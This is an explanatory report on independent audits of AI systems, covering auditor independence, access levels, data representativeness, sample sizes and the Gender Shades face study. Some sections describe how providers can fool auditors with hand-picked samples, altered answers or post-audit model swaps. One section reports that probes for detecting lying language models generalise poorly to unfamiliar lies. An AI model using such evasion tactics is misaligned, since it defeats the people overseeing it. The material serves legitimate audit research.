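# Independent Audits of AI Systems: Who Runs Them, How Open Their Methods Are, and How Training Data Is Checked

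## What counts as an independent audit, and what counts as representative data

An AI audit is a structured examination in which an auditor compares an AI system's behaviour, or the conduct of the company behind it, with stated criteria and reports the result to people who did not build the system. Auditors have examined software that screens job applicants, recognises faces or scores criminal defendants, and lawmakers now want the same for the largest general-purpose models. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires the biggest developers to undergo a yearly outside audit from 2028. California created a scheme in September 2026 to designate "independent verification organizations", but nobody has to hire one (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). How useful an audit is depends largely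 on how independent the auditor is of the vendor (the company that builds or sells the system), and on whether the data used to build and test the system resembles the people it will be used on.

Aon, a large consulting firm, sells online tests that employers use to screen applicants, and by its own count administers more than 30 million assessments a year. Its marketing pages called the tests "bias-free" and promised "no adverse impact", meaning that no group of applicants would lose out disproportionately. In May 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil-rights organisation, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. The ACLU's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) alleges that a personality questionnaire disadvantages autistic people and that a cognitive game called gridChallenge has racial disparities. According to the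 news site Legal Dive, the complaint's evidence on race includes a study by Aon itself, in which Asian, Black, Hispanic and multiracial test-takers all scored lower on average than white test-takers, with the largest gap for Black test-takers.

These are allegations, and a gap in average scores does not settle them. Whether that gap carries over to who gets an interview depends on where each employer sets the pass mark. Those who might check the allegations have access to different information. Aon has the scores and the test design, while each employer has records of only its own applicants. The ACLU had Aon's marketing, some of its documentation and a client who had encountered the tests when applying for a job. The ACLU's *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024), a set of short fact sheets on the products, lists as "unknown" whether Aon or its customers ever analysed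 gridChallenge for adverse impact in any other way. A federal agency could demand the records.

### Audits, evaluations and certificates

The word "audit" came to AI from older fields that used it differently. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces one use to financial accounting, where a British act of 1844 required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Another use comes from social science, where an audit study is a field experiment. In the best-known example, from 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés and found that white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. An accountant needs the company's cooperation to see its books, while a social scientist has to test the company without its knowledge. AI auditing uses both approaches, and much of the argument about independence arises because people have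 different ones in mind.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers usable definitions of three related terms. Evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification is confirming that a particular claim is true. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Running gridChallenge on a thousand volunteers and tabulating the scores would be an evaluation. It becomes an audit once somebody compares the scores with the claim of "no adverse impact" and a stated threshold.

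Certification goes a step further because a body publicly declares that a system has met a standard. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, quotes one company's comment describing certificates as "public-facing documentation". Certificates are useful because a buyer can read one without seeing the evidence, but this also makes them dangerous.

### Whose auditor?

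*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, sorts audits by the auditor's relationship to the company. A company's own staff conduct first-party audits, contractors conduct second-party audits, and people with no contractual relationship to the company conduct third-party audits. Amazon's internal review of an experimental hiring algorithm was a first-party audit, and the company abandoned the algorithm after the reviewers found that it discriminated against women. The consultancy ORCAA conducted a second-party audit of HireVue, which sells candidate-screening software. Journalists at ProPublica conducted a third-party audit of a commercial risk score and showed that it falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

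*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), published the same year, defines the categories differently. A second party is the other side of a contract, such as a public body that buys an AI product and has it checked for bias. A third party is an "ostensibly independent" organisation engaged specifically to do the audit. The paper's example is a non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess the human-rights effects of its entry into Myanmar, which would be second-party under Costanza-Chock and colleagues' definitions. Work like ProPublica's is not strictly an audit under the convention the paper reports. Deborah Raji is an author of both papers, so the differences hardly reflect a dispute between rival groups. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that the terminology is not settled.

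The definition of an independent audit matters because the label "third-party" helps companies sell their products. The hiring-software company pymetrics paid outside academics to examine its code, and several of its employees co-wrote the resulting paper. The company then marketed the work as a third-party audit. Many researchers objected in an open letter.

"Commissioned" and "uninvited" are clearer terms than "independent". In a commissioned audit, the auditee (the organisation under examination) chooses the outside auditor, pays it or admits it on agreed terms. In an uninvited audit, outsiders need no permission or contract from the auditee. ORCAA's work for HireVue was commissioned. ProPublica's work was uninvited, as is an inspection by a regulator with legal powers of entry. Neither term is a judgment of an audit's quality, because an uninvited auditor can be biased and a commissioned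 one can have a contract that protects its independence.

### Who controls what

Who controls each step of an audit is a better guide to its independence than its label. Kalkar and colleagues observe that the large AI companies mostly decide what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how others interpret the results. The same questions apply to any audit, which may be independent in some of these respects but not in others.

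Money is the obvious threat to an auditor's independence, since an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to observe cooling-off periods when they move between industry and auditing. They also call for payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the organizations they audit. Formal standards of independence try to codify such rules. But working for free doesn't make an auditor independent, because a company that gives unpaid evaluators access can still restrict what they report.

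An audit's choice of questions can mislead readers in a way that is harder to notice, because every number in the report may be correct. Raji and colleagues cite criticism of Twitter, Facebook and HireVue for promoting a narrow focus on fairness while drawing attention away from privacy, misinformation and whether the product works. A hiring test that passes equal shares of every group would do well on such an audit even if it didn't predict job performance.

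Audits also differ in how much access the auditor has. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes a range of grey-box arrangements in between, as well as "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, source code, internal test results and the training data. An auditor can therefore have complete white-box access to a model without seeing any of its training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code as white-box, but it likewise notes that white-box access typically leaves out the training data. It defends black-box access as the minimum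 for any audit because such access yields evidence about the actual system, which is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that the minimum isn't enough.

Access also includes data and time. If the vendor supplies the test cases, its choice of cases partly determines the result. Kalkar and colleagues report that evaluators have complained of very short deadlines.

The last steps of an audit, interpreting and publishing the results, can undo all the earlier ones. HireVue drew criticism for misrepresenting ORCAA's findings and for requiring people to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the report. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators in their labs with "employee-like" privileges. This would give evaluators much more access, but Kalkar and colleagues already report tensions over what those evaluators may publish.

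### Why a vendor's own test still counts

Vendor-run evaluations are still useful because company staff know the system, hold the data and can fix what they find. NTIA judged in 2024 that internal evaluations were more mature and robust than independent ones. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company lacks the credibility of a party without a conflict of interest, but such a party may lack the company's insider access.

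A vendor's result deserves the most weight when it goes against the vendor's interest. Aon's score gaps are an example, since the company has no obvious reason to invent them. A flattering result needs more support, and vendors often give little. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines 39 fact sheets that vendors filled in for public-sector buyers. Twenty-one contained no performance results, and some of the others gave figures such as 90% accuracy on "internal testing" without describing the test. Better disclosure would help, but only up to a point. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) praises several AI companies' self-evaluations for their sophisticated methods and openness, but still objects that the companies are evaluating themselves. An industry association also told NTIA that firms would look less hard for problems if they had to publish their internal assessments.

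### Representative of whom?

Training data is what the model learned from, and audit data is what the auditor tests it on. Both can differ from the reference population, the people on whom someone will use the system. Suppose a vendor trains a screening tool on the staff records of London banks, an auditor tests it on last year's applicants to the same banks, and a supermarket chain in Leeds buys it. Even if the audit is flawless, the supermarket learns very little from it about how the tool will perform on its own applicants.

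Developers commonly hold back part of a dataset to test the model. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, warn against reading too much into a good score on this test. A good score shows that the model works on similar data, but the whole dataset may not represent the setting where the model is used.

"Representative" has several conflicting meanings. The most familiar is proportional match, where each group has the same share of the sample as it has of the population. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) adopts this meaning and points out that nobody can demonstrate a match to a population whose distribution is unknown. A second meaning is coverage, where every relevant group appears, at whatever share. A third, stricter than coverage, requires enough cases in each group to learn from or to measure an error rate.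 A fourth is fit to the place and time of use, which a dataset can lose even if its records stay the same.

A dataset that matches a population's proportions can include too few people from a small group to cover its subgroups or measure its error rate well. In a town where 90% of people belong to group A, 9% to group B and 1% to group C, a perfectly proportional dataset of 200 people would have 180 from A, 18 from B and 2 from C. If coverage requires both men and women in each of three age bands, at least four of group C's six categories would be empty. With two people, the observed error rate for group C could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. To include 100 people from group C and keep the proportions, the auditor would need 10,000 people in all.

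The alternative is to take 100 people from each group, but that distorts the overall error rate. Suppose the system errs on 5% of people in group A, 5% in group B and 35% in group C. The balanced dataset exposes the problem in group C, but its overall error rate is 15%, compared with 5.3% across the town. An auditor can correct the overall rate by reweighting the groups, but reweighting can't make an estimate based on two people reliable.

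Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, tested this on real census data from California, where Native Americans made up 0.9% of the records. They trained simple income-prediction models on samples of about 31,000 people. Some samples were proportional by age, sex and race, while others favoured people from sparsely populated regions of the data, to improve coverage. Sampling for coverage raised the overall prediction error by about 5% and cut the disparity between predictions for White and Native American people by about a third. A smaller disparity in predicted income does not necessarily mean better predictions for Native Americans, but a second measure of disparity, which takes actual incomes into account, also fell. The trade-off between error and disparity depended on the sampling method. A milder way of sampling for coverage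 raised the error by less than 1% and cut the disparity by about a tenth.

It is easy to neglect whether data fit the place where a system will be used. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a review of clinical AI studies that trained on patients from identifiable US states. Of these studies, 71% used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states contributed no patients. Whether past data fit the future is a harder problem. Chasalow and Levy describe how American life insurers in the 1880s used the 1870 census and other data to justify paying Black customers two-thirds of the standard benefit for the same premium. Better sampling could have answered opponents' objection that figures from so soon after slavery could not represent the future, but not their argument that equal treatment was a right whatever the figures showed.

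Researchers use "representative" loosely. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard checked 108 papers that introduced datasets at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021 and found that 61% used the word in the sense of coverage, 14% used it in the sense of a miniature, and 9% simply asserted that their data was representative. A vendor's claim that "we trained on representative data" can be checked only once the vendor names the population, the purpose and the sense of the word. An auditor can then apply statistical tests.

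### The basic measurements

Most of the evidence on AI audits comes in a handful of measures.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of a group that receives the favourable decision | 30 of 100 women get an interview: 30% |
| Impact ratio | A group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group | Women 30%, men 50%: 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 |
| Selection-rate gap | One group's selection rate minus another's | 50% − 30% = 20 percentage points |
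| Error rate | Share of all cases that the system gets wrong | 30 mistakes in 1,000 face comparisons: 3% |
| Sensitivity, or true positive rate | Share of the true cases that the system catches | The system flags 40 of 50 patients who have the disease: 80% |
| AUC (area under the curve) | Chance that the model ranks a true case above a false one | With an AUC of 0.80, a random sick patient outscores a random healthy one 80% of the time |

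US regulators treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact under the "four-fifths rule". The ratio can disagree with the gap between selection rates. Rates of 2% and 4% are only two points apart but fail the rule, with a ratio of 0.5. Rates of 80% and 96% are sixteen points apart and pass, with a ratio of 0.83. Error rates mislead when true cases are rare. If 5 people in 1,000 have a disease, a model that flags nobody has an error rate of 0.5% and a sensitivity of zero. AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases, not how it performs at the cut-off a hospital or employer picks.

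Pooling data across jobs can hide a disparity. For example, a tool might screen 100 Black and 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, and the same numbers for finance jobs. It advances 60 Black and 40 white applicants for the warehouse jobs, and 20 Black and 40 white applicants for the finance jobs. Each group's overall selection rate is 40%, so the impact ratio is 1.0, but for the finance jobs alone it is 0.5.

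Sarah Bana, an economist at Chapman University, gave a similar illustration to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, and said her own data roughly followed that pattern. Bommasani and Bana (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4 million real applications screened by a single vendor's algorithms and calculated the impact for each position. Of all applications from Black candidates, 25.87% went to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants; for Asian candidates the figure was 14.74%. The vendor was pymetrics, according to eWeek's *Stanford Study*, and only about one position in ten had adverse impact against Black applicants.

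## What an auditor can prove from limited access: theory and simulation

### How many people to test

Bommasani and Bana had 4 million applications to analyse. Most auditors have far fewer, and have to work out how much of a gap between two groups could be chance. Suppose a screening tool selects about 30% of applicants, and an auditor wants to measure the gap between two groups' selection rates to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The margin of error on the gap is

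1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the sample from each group, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. With both rates at 0.3, each p(1 − p) is 0.21. If the groups are the same size and the margin is 0.02, then each group needs 1.96² × 0.42 / 0.02² people, which is about 4,030, or 8,070 in all.

Suppose one group makes up only 5% of applicants and the auditor samples at random. The total becomes 1.96² × 0.21 × (1/0.05 + 1/0.95) / 0.02², or about 42,500 people. About 2,100 of them belong to the small group, and they account for nearly all the uncertainty, so testing another 10,000 people from the large group would barely reduce it.

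So an audit sample need not have the same mix of groups as the population. An auditor who knows in advance who belongs to which group can take equal numbers from each, and needs only a fifth as many people. The sample still has to be random within each group. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) proposes the minimum number of people from each group as the natural measure of an audit's size, which makes the audit of 42,500 people smaller than the audit of 8,070.

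These figures are for measuring a gap. Detecting one reliably takes more people, as *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point gap has to replace 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, which roughly doubles both totals, to about 16,500 and 86,800. The most efficient split between groups is in proportion to each group's standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), so equal groups aren't always best. With selection rates of 50% and 10%, the auditor should test five people from the first group for every three from the second.

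Comparing error rates requires even more data. To compare sensitivity, the auditor needs to know the correct answer for each person and can use only the people for whom that answer is positive. In Singh and colleagues' example, a model that predicts income from US survey data, comparing sensitivity took about 1.6 times as many people as comparing selection rates.

Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how high a group's rejection rate would have to be, given its size, before an auditor could rule out chance. In a simplified version of the calculation, if a tool rejects 70% of all applicants, the probability that it rejects all eight members of a subgroup by chance is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so an auditor could not rule out chance even if the tool rejected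 all eight.

Audit results near a pass mark can also change with the numerical settings used to run the model, such as lower-precision arithmetic. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares audits of the same models under different settings. Of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose 95% interval contained the threshold, 6 changed with the settings. None of the other 43 did. If an auditor publishes "pass" without the interval, readers can't tell whether the interval contained the threshold.

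These calculations assume that the auditor can sample the target population. *P2NIA* (2025) points out that the standard definitions of fairness implicitly assume access to the real distribution of inputs. If an auditor can't sample the target population, Singh and colleagues advise limiting the conclusions to the population the auditor could sample.

### Records the company picks

A company can give an auditor thousands of genuine records and still mislead them by choosing which ones. Suppose a model selects 60% of one group and 30% of another, an impact ratio of 0.5. The company supplies 500 records from each group. It draws the first group's records at random, so about 300 are selections. From the second group, it picks 250 people the model selected and 250 it rejected. The auditor sees selection rates of about 60% and 50% and correctly calculates an impact ratio of about 0.83, which passes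 the four-fifths rule.

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studied how far a company could take this. In its set-up, the auditor sees only the sample, while a supervisory authority, such as a banking regulator, can demand the full dataset and check whether the sample resembles it. The crude trick above would fail that check. In an honest random draw of 500 people from the second group, the selection rate would fall between about 26% and 34% in 95% of draws, so 50% would stand out. With only 20 people, an honest draw would reach 50% about one time in twenty.

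A careful company would make smaller changes to both groups, so the authority would need more sensitive tests. Lafargue and colleagues used seven, built on four measures. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares how common each kind of record is in the sample and in the full data. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the records would have to move to turn one dataset into the other. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and the maximum mean discrepancy compares averages of many functions of the data. For all but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the authority draws many random samples from the full dataset and flags the company's sample if it differs from the full data by more than 95% of the random samples do.

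The researchers then took the role of a dishonest company that knew the tests. They tried several ways of choosing or altering records, and repeatedly drew samples, looking for the highest impact ratio they could reach without any of the seven tests detecting the manipulation.

| Dataset | Impact ratio in the full data | Highest undetected, 10% sample | Highest undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
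| Adult (census income) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

On four of the seven datasets, the company couldn't get near 0.8 without being detected. Two of the three datasets where it succeeded, income and travel time, started fairly close to the threshold. The fraud data started at 0.35, but only about 1% of its cases are positive, so changing a few records changes the ratio a lot. Doubling the sample size made cheating harder on every dataset. Combining tests also helped detect cheating, because samples that passed one test often failed another. For instance, invented records close to real ones could pass the Wasserstein test, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence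 becomes infinite when a sample contains something absent from the original.

None of this works without a trustworthy reference. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2019), which introduced the problem, tested its biased samples against an ideal detector that had its own independent sample from the true population. An auditor with only the company's sample has nothing to compare it with. A "full" dataset that the company compiled for the audit isn't much better, since the company could have picked those records too. Records that its customers hold, or that the company had to file for another purpose, would be harder to tailor. Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors not let the company choose the sample.

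### Changing the answers, or the model

An auditor can avoid relying on hand-picked records by running its own test cases through the model. The company can still cheat by altering the answers during the audit or changing the model afterwards.

In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays accurate for every model the company could switch to without contradicting its earlier answers. An audit that uses random queries can fail this test badly. In their example, the model rejects everyone in one group, and the auditor queries a random half of the other group. The estimate is accurate at the time of the audit, but the company can then reverse its decisions on the half the auditor didn't query and shift the gap between the two groups' acceptance rates by up to 50 percentage points.

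Their remedy requires the auditor to know what kind of model the company uses. Suppose a lender approves everyone above some income cutoff between €0 and €100,000. The auditor asks about an applicant who earns €50,000. If the lender approves, the cutoff is no higher than €50,000, and the auditor asks about €25,000 next. Ten questions narrow the cutoff to a range of about €100. Every cutoff in that range gives nearly the same gap between groups, so the lender can't change the gap much without contradicting its earlier answers.

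The general method works the same way. The auditor tracks every model of the known type that fits the answers so far (the "version space") and calculates the gap each would produce in the population. The auditor then chooses the query that would leave the least work if it got the least helpful answer possible. Once the largest and smallest remaining gaps differ by no more than twice the permitted error, the auditor stops and reports the midpoint.

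No deterministic method needs fewer queries than Yan and Zhang's in the worst case, but finding the best query is computationally intractable, so they also designed a practical randomised version with a similar guarantee. Halving the error takes four times as many queries with random sampling, but only a fixed number of extra queries when the auditor can learn the model itself, as with simple linear models and well-behaved data. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) applies this kind of active querying to black-box language models.

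A large neural network can memorise arbitrary exceptions, so its answers to some queries needn't constrain its behaviour on the rest. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, cite a proof that for sufficiently flexible models no black-box strategy beats random sampling. They also calculate that after B queries, the company can still widen the gap between the two groups by at least (N − B)/s, where N is the number of decisions it could reverse to widen the gap and s is the size of the larger group.

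Suppose a company selects 300 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. To favour men as much as possible, it would accept the 700 men it rejected and reject the 300 women it selected, changing 1,000 decisions, so N is 1,000. Even if the auditor aimed 400 queries at those people, the company could change the other 600 decisions after the audit and open a gap of 60 percentage points where the audit found none. This worst case assumes a company with unlimited computing power that wants to discriminate as much as it can. When Verma and colleagues tried it with real model types, the gap widened by less than the bound. Still, an auditor can learn little from a single audit, however large, about a flexible model that the company can replace the next day.

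A provider can hide a small amount of unfairness by altering very few answers during an audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) report in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that, with 200 people in each group, changing two of the 400 answers can hide one percentage point of unfairness. An auditor can plant queries whose true answers are already known, but five of these would have only about a 2% chance of exposing two altered answers, even if each had an 80% chance of going unrecognised by the provider. Cheating is easier still when the groups differ in size, because each altered answer in the smaller group moves its selection rate further.

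A company can tailor its answers only if it can see the questions. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up. They propose making the company commit to answers for a large pool of cases, from which the auditor retrieves a random subset using a cryptographic method that hides which answers it took. To deceive the auditor, the company then has to falsify answers across the whole pool. In simulations this often doubled the chance of detection, but the chance stayed very low where the smaller group made up only 8% of the pool. Cryptographic proofs about how a company trained its model are also possible, but generally need more cooperation from the company.

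### Trading access for data

Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by varying the auditor's access, data and compute. Access ranged from the model's final output, to its raw score, to its hidden layers, working back from the one nearest the output. Data was the number of queries or transcripts. Compute was the size of the "probe", a neural network that they trained to do the auditor's job. They ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

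The first task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions, using 1,650 small classifiers built by the researchers. Data and compute mattered most. With moderately large probes, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the gap is a property of the outputs, which an auditor can already see. Compute may have helped partly because of the method, since the probe has to learn something close to subtracting one average from another, which an auditor could do directly.

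The second task was to spot dishonest answers from 1,500 small classifiers. The dishonest developer reported the model's genuine response to a different input, chosen so that the decision flipped but the model's confidence looked similar. A probe given only the decisions did no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.50 regardless of the amount of data or compute. Averaged over the other settings, access to the raw score raised the AUC by 0.08, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

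The third task used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and the probe had to tell whether a reply was a lie. Access to one hidden layer raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Extra data could make up for some of the missing access, but not all of it. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.92 for one hidden layer and 100 transcripts. With one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, it was 0.98. The exception was Mistral, where extra data could make up for the lack of access to hidden layers.

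Whether an auditor can accept more data in place of access depends on the task. More data works well for measuring a fairness gap, so a vendor that wants to protect its trade secrets could reasonably offer many more queries instead of access to the system's internals. However, no number of yes-or-no decisions is enough to catch a vendor substituting answers. The fairness result assumes honest answers, and an auditor who accepts queries instead of access gives up something that would help to show whether the answers are honest.

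Even with more access, the lie-detection probes didn't generalize well to new kinds of lies. They were trained on data from models instructed to deceive. With maximum data and full access, they scored 0.99 on that kind of lie but averaged 0.67 on kinds not in their training data. In one of these, a model changes its answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose. There, the probes for two of the models were close to chance, and extra data tended to make transfer worse.

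### What summary tables leave out

Companies often offer auditors totals instead of individual records. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated how this affects audits, using data on about 26,000 people on parole in the US state of Georgia and 222,000 low-income New Yorkers. They trained models to predict reoffending and public health coverage, then used different kinds of data to audit the models for racial disparities. The most restricted auditor received only a confusion matrix for each group, a table showing how many of the model's positive and negative predictions were correct and incorrect.

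The tables measured the disparity accurately, even after the researchers added random noise to protect privacy, except when the sample was small and the noise was heavy. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only such tables when it investigated the Dutch tax administration's childcare-benefit fraud algorithm in 2021, and its analysis was used in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination.

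With only a table by race, an auditor can't tell whether the disparity is worse for Black women or concentrated in one region unless the company agrees to produce another table. The auditor also can't investigate what causes the disparity. Zaccour and colleagues conclude that tables suit public reporting and a first diagnosis but should not replace access to individual records. Trust is also a problem, because an auditor who sees only the table can't run Lafargue and colleagues' tests on the individual records behind it.

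However, poor individual records can be worse than good tables. More than 10% of the simulated audits found a disparity in the wrong direction with samples of 1,000 parolees, and a quarter did with samples of 500. Leaving out an important input made large disparities look smaller. In the New York data, estimates became unreliable once two or three of the least important inputs were missing, and an outside auditor may not know the full list of inputs.

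Synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real records, did worst. Companies like it because it seems to protect privacy. Wherever the real data contained a disparity, the synthetic data understated it. Data from one generator, PrivBayes, suggested parity whether the true disparity was large or small. A regulator would do better to accept an accurate table than a synthetic dataset, even though the dataset seems to give much more access.

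### When two auditors share a blind spot

A second audit seems an obvious safeguard against the failures of the first. If each auditor misses 20% of flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But mistakes are often related. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a standard formula for the chance that both miss a flaw:

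pA pB + ρ √( pA(1 − pA) pB(1 − pB) )

Here pA and pB are the two auditors' chances of missing a given flaw, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If both chances are 0.2, the square root is 0.16, so the chance that both miss the flaw is 0.04 when ρ is 0, 0.12 when ρ is 0.5, and 0.20 when ρ is 1. Out of 1,000 flaws, the first auditor would miss 200. The second would catch 160 of those if ρ is 0, but only 80 if ρ is 0.5.

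A weaker auditor can therefore be the better choice. An auditor who misses 40% of flaws, but for unrelated reasons, would bring the joint miss rate down to 8%, compared with 12% for the more skilled but correlated auditor. Adding more correlated auditors doesn't help much, because n auditors with correlation ρ provide the equivalent of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent opinions, which never reaches two when ρ is 0.5.

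Ghanem and Al-Bander mainly study AI systems that audit other AI systems, where both may rely on the same underlying model. They cite a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families amounted to only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring generated text, so the figure may not hold for audits. Most of the paper's other numbers follow from values they chose for illustration and did not measure.

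Human auditors can share blind spots, for example when the vendor and an outside auditor test a hiring tool on the same unrepresentative applicants. Earlier research found a similar problem in software. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Later theorists explained that some inputs are hard for everybody.

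### From toy classifiers to real products

The classifiers in Goyal and colleagues' first two tasks take five inputs, one of them a yes-or-no group label, and learn from a few thousand synthetic cases. A hiring tool may read CVs or score applicants' performance in games, and the records may not include applicants' race. Access, data and compute might rank in the same order of importance for such a tool, but there is no reason to expect the same numbers.

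The simulated auditors could also train their probes on more than a thousand classifiers whose true gaps or dishonest answers the researchers already knew. An auditor of Aon's gridChallenge would not have a thousand versions of it with known flaws to train on. The dishonest developers in the simulation also followed a single script, and the lie detectors' fall from 0.99 to 0.67 shows how much detection can worsen when the deception is unfamiliar.

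Simulations also can't show how often companies cheat. Lafargue and colleagues calculated what a dishonest company could do undetected, and Verma and colleagues calculated what it could do at the extreme. Neither calculation includes the probability that a given vendor would try either, and more synthetic data won't reveal it.

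## Controlled tests of commercial systems by outsiders

Outsiders have to run a commercial product to find out how it behaves. They collect cases for which they know both the right answer and each person's group, submit the same cases to several products, and compare the error rates by group. They need only black-box access, and the vendor has no say in which cases they use.

### Gender Shades

This design became famous through a 2017 test of software, sold by several companies, that labels a face as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested whether the software worked equally well on darker and lighter skin. They built their own face dataset because about 80% or more of the people in the two standard datasets they looked at had lighter skin.

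"Gender Shades" used the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Politicians are public figures with known names, and government websites post their photographs under permissive licences. These six parliaments also have an unusually high share of women, and the typical skin colours of the African and Nordic populations are near opposite ends of the human range. The set contained about 270 darker-skinned women, 320 darker-skinned men, 295 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men.

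Buolamwini, Gebru and a third person labelled each face by sex and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. They used skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and a single category can cover many shades. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types and helps dermatologists judge the risk of skin cancer. Labels based on photographs can easily be off by one type, so Buolamwini and Gebru merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker". They judged sex from names, titles and appearance, and used only two categories because the products did.

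In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. None of the three companies mentioned the training data in its documentation. The table gives the share of faces each product mislabelled.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
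| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A buyer who saw only the last column would have thought the products were decent. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Splitting the results by skin type alone would have hidden much of this disparity, because Face++ did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men.

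The paper lists Gebru's affiliation as Microsoft Research, so one of the testers worked for a vendor being tested, and Microsoft's product performed best. This connection probably matters less than it would if the method were secret, because the paper describes the face set in enough detail for others to rebuild it. Microsoft's result was also poor for darker-skinned women, with an error rate of one in five.

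A bigger worry is that the gap might have come from the photography. Nearly all the darker-skinned politicians sat in African parliaments and nearly all the lighter-skinned ones in Nordic parliaments, and the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were consistent and showed members of both skin groups. The error rates for darker-skinned women barely changed, at 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM.

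No product mislabelled any of the lighter-skinned South African women, but there were only about 27 of them. A product with a true error rate of 10% would still make no errors on a group that small about 6% of the time. However, there were more than 150 darker-skinned women, enough to make it hard to attribute the whole gap to differences between countries' photographs.

Skin colour itself may not have caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the products' training data. This is plausible, but they couldn't check it because they had no access to that data.

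### What the named companies did next

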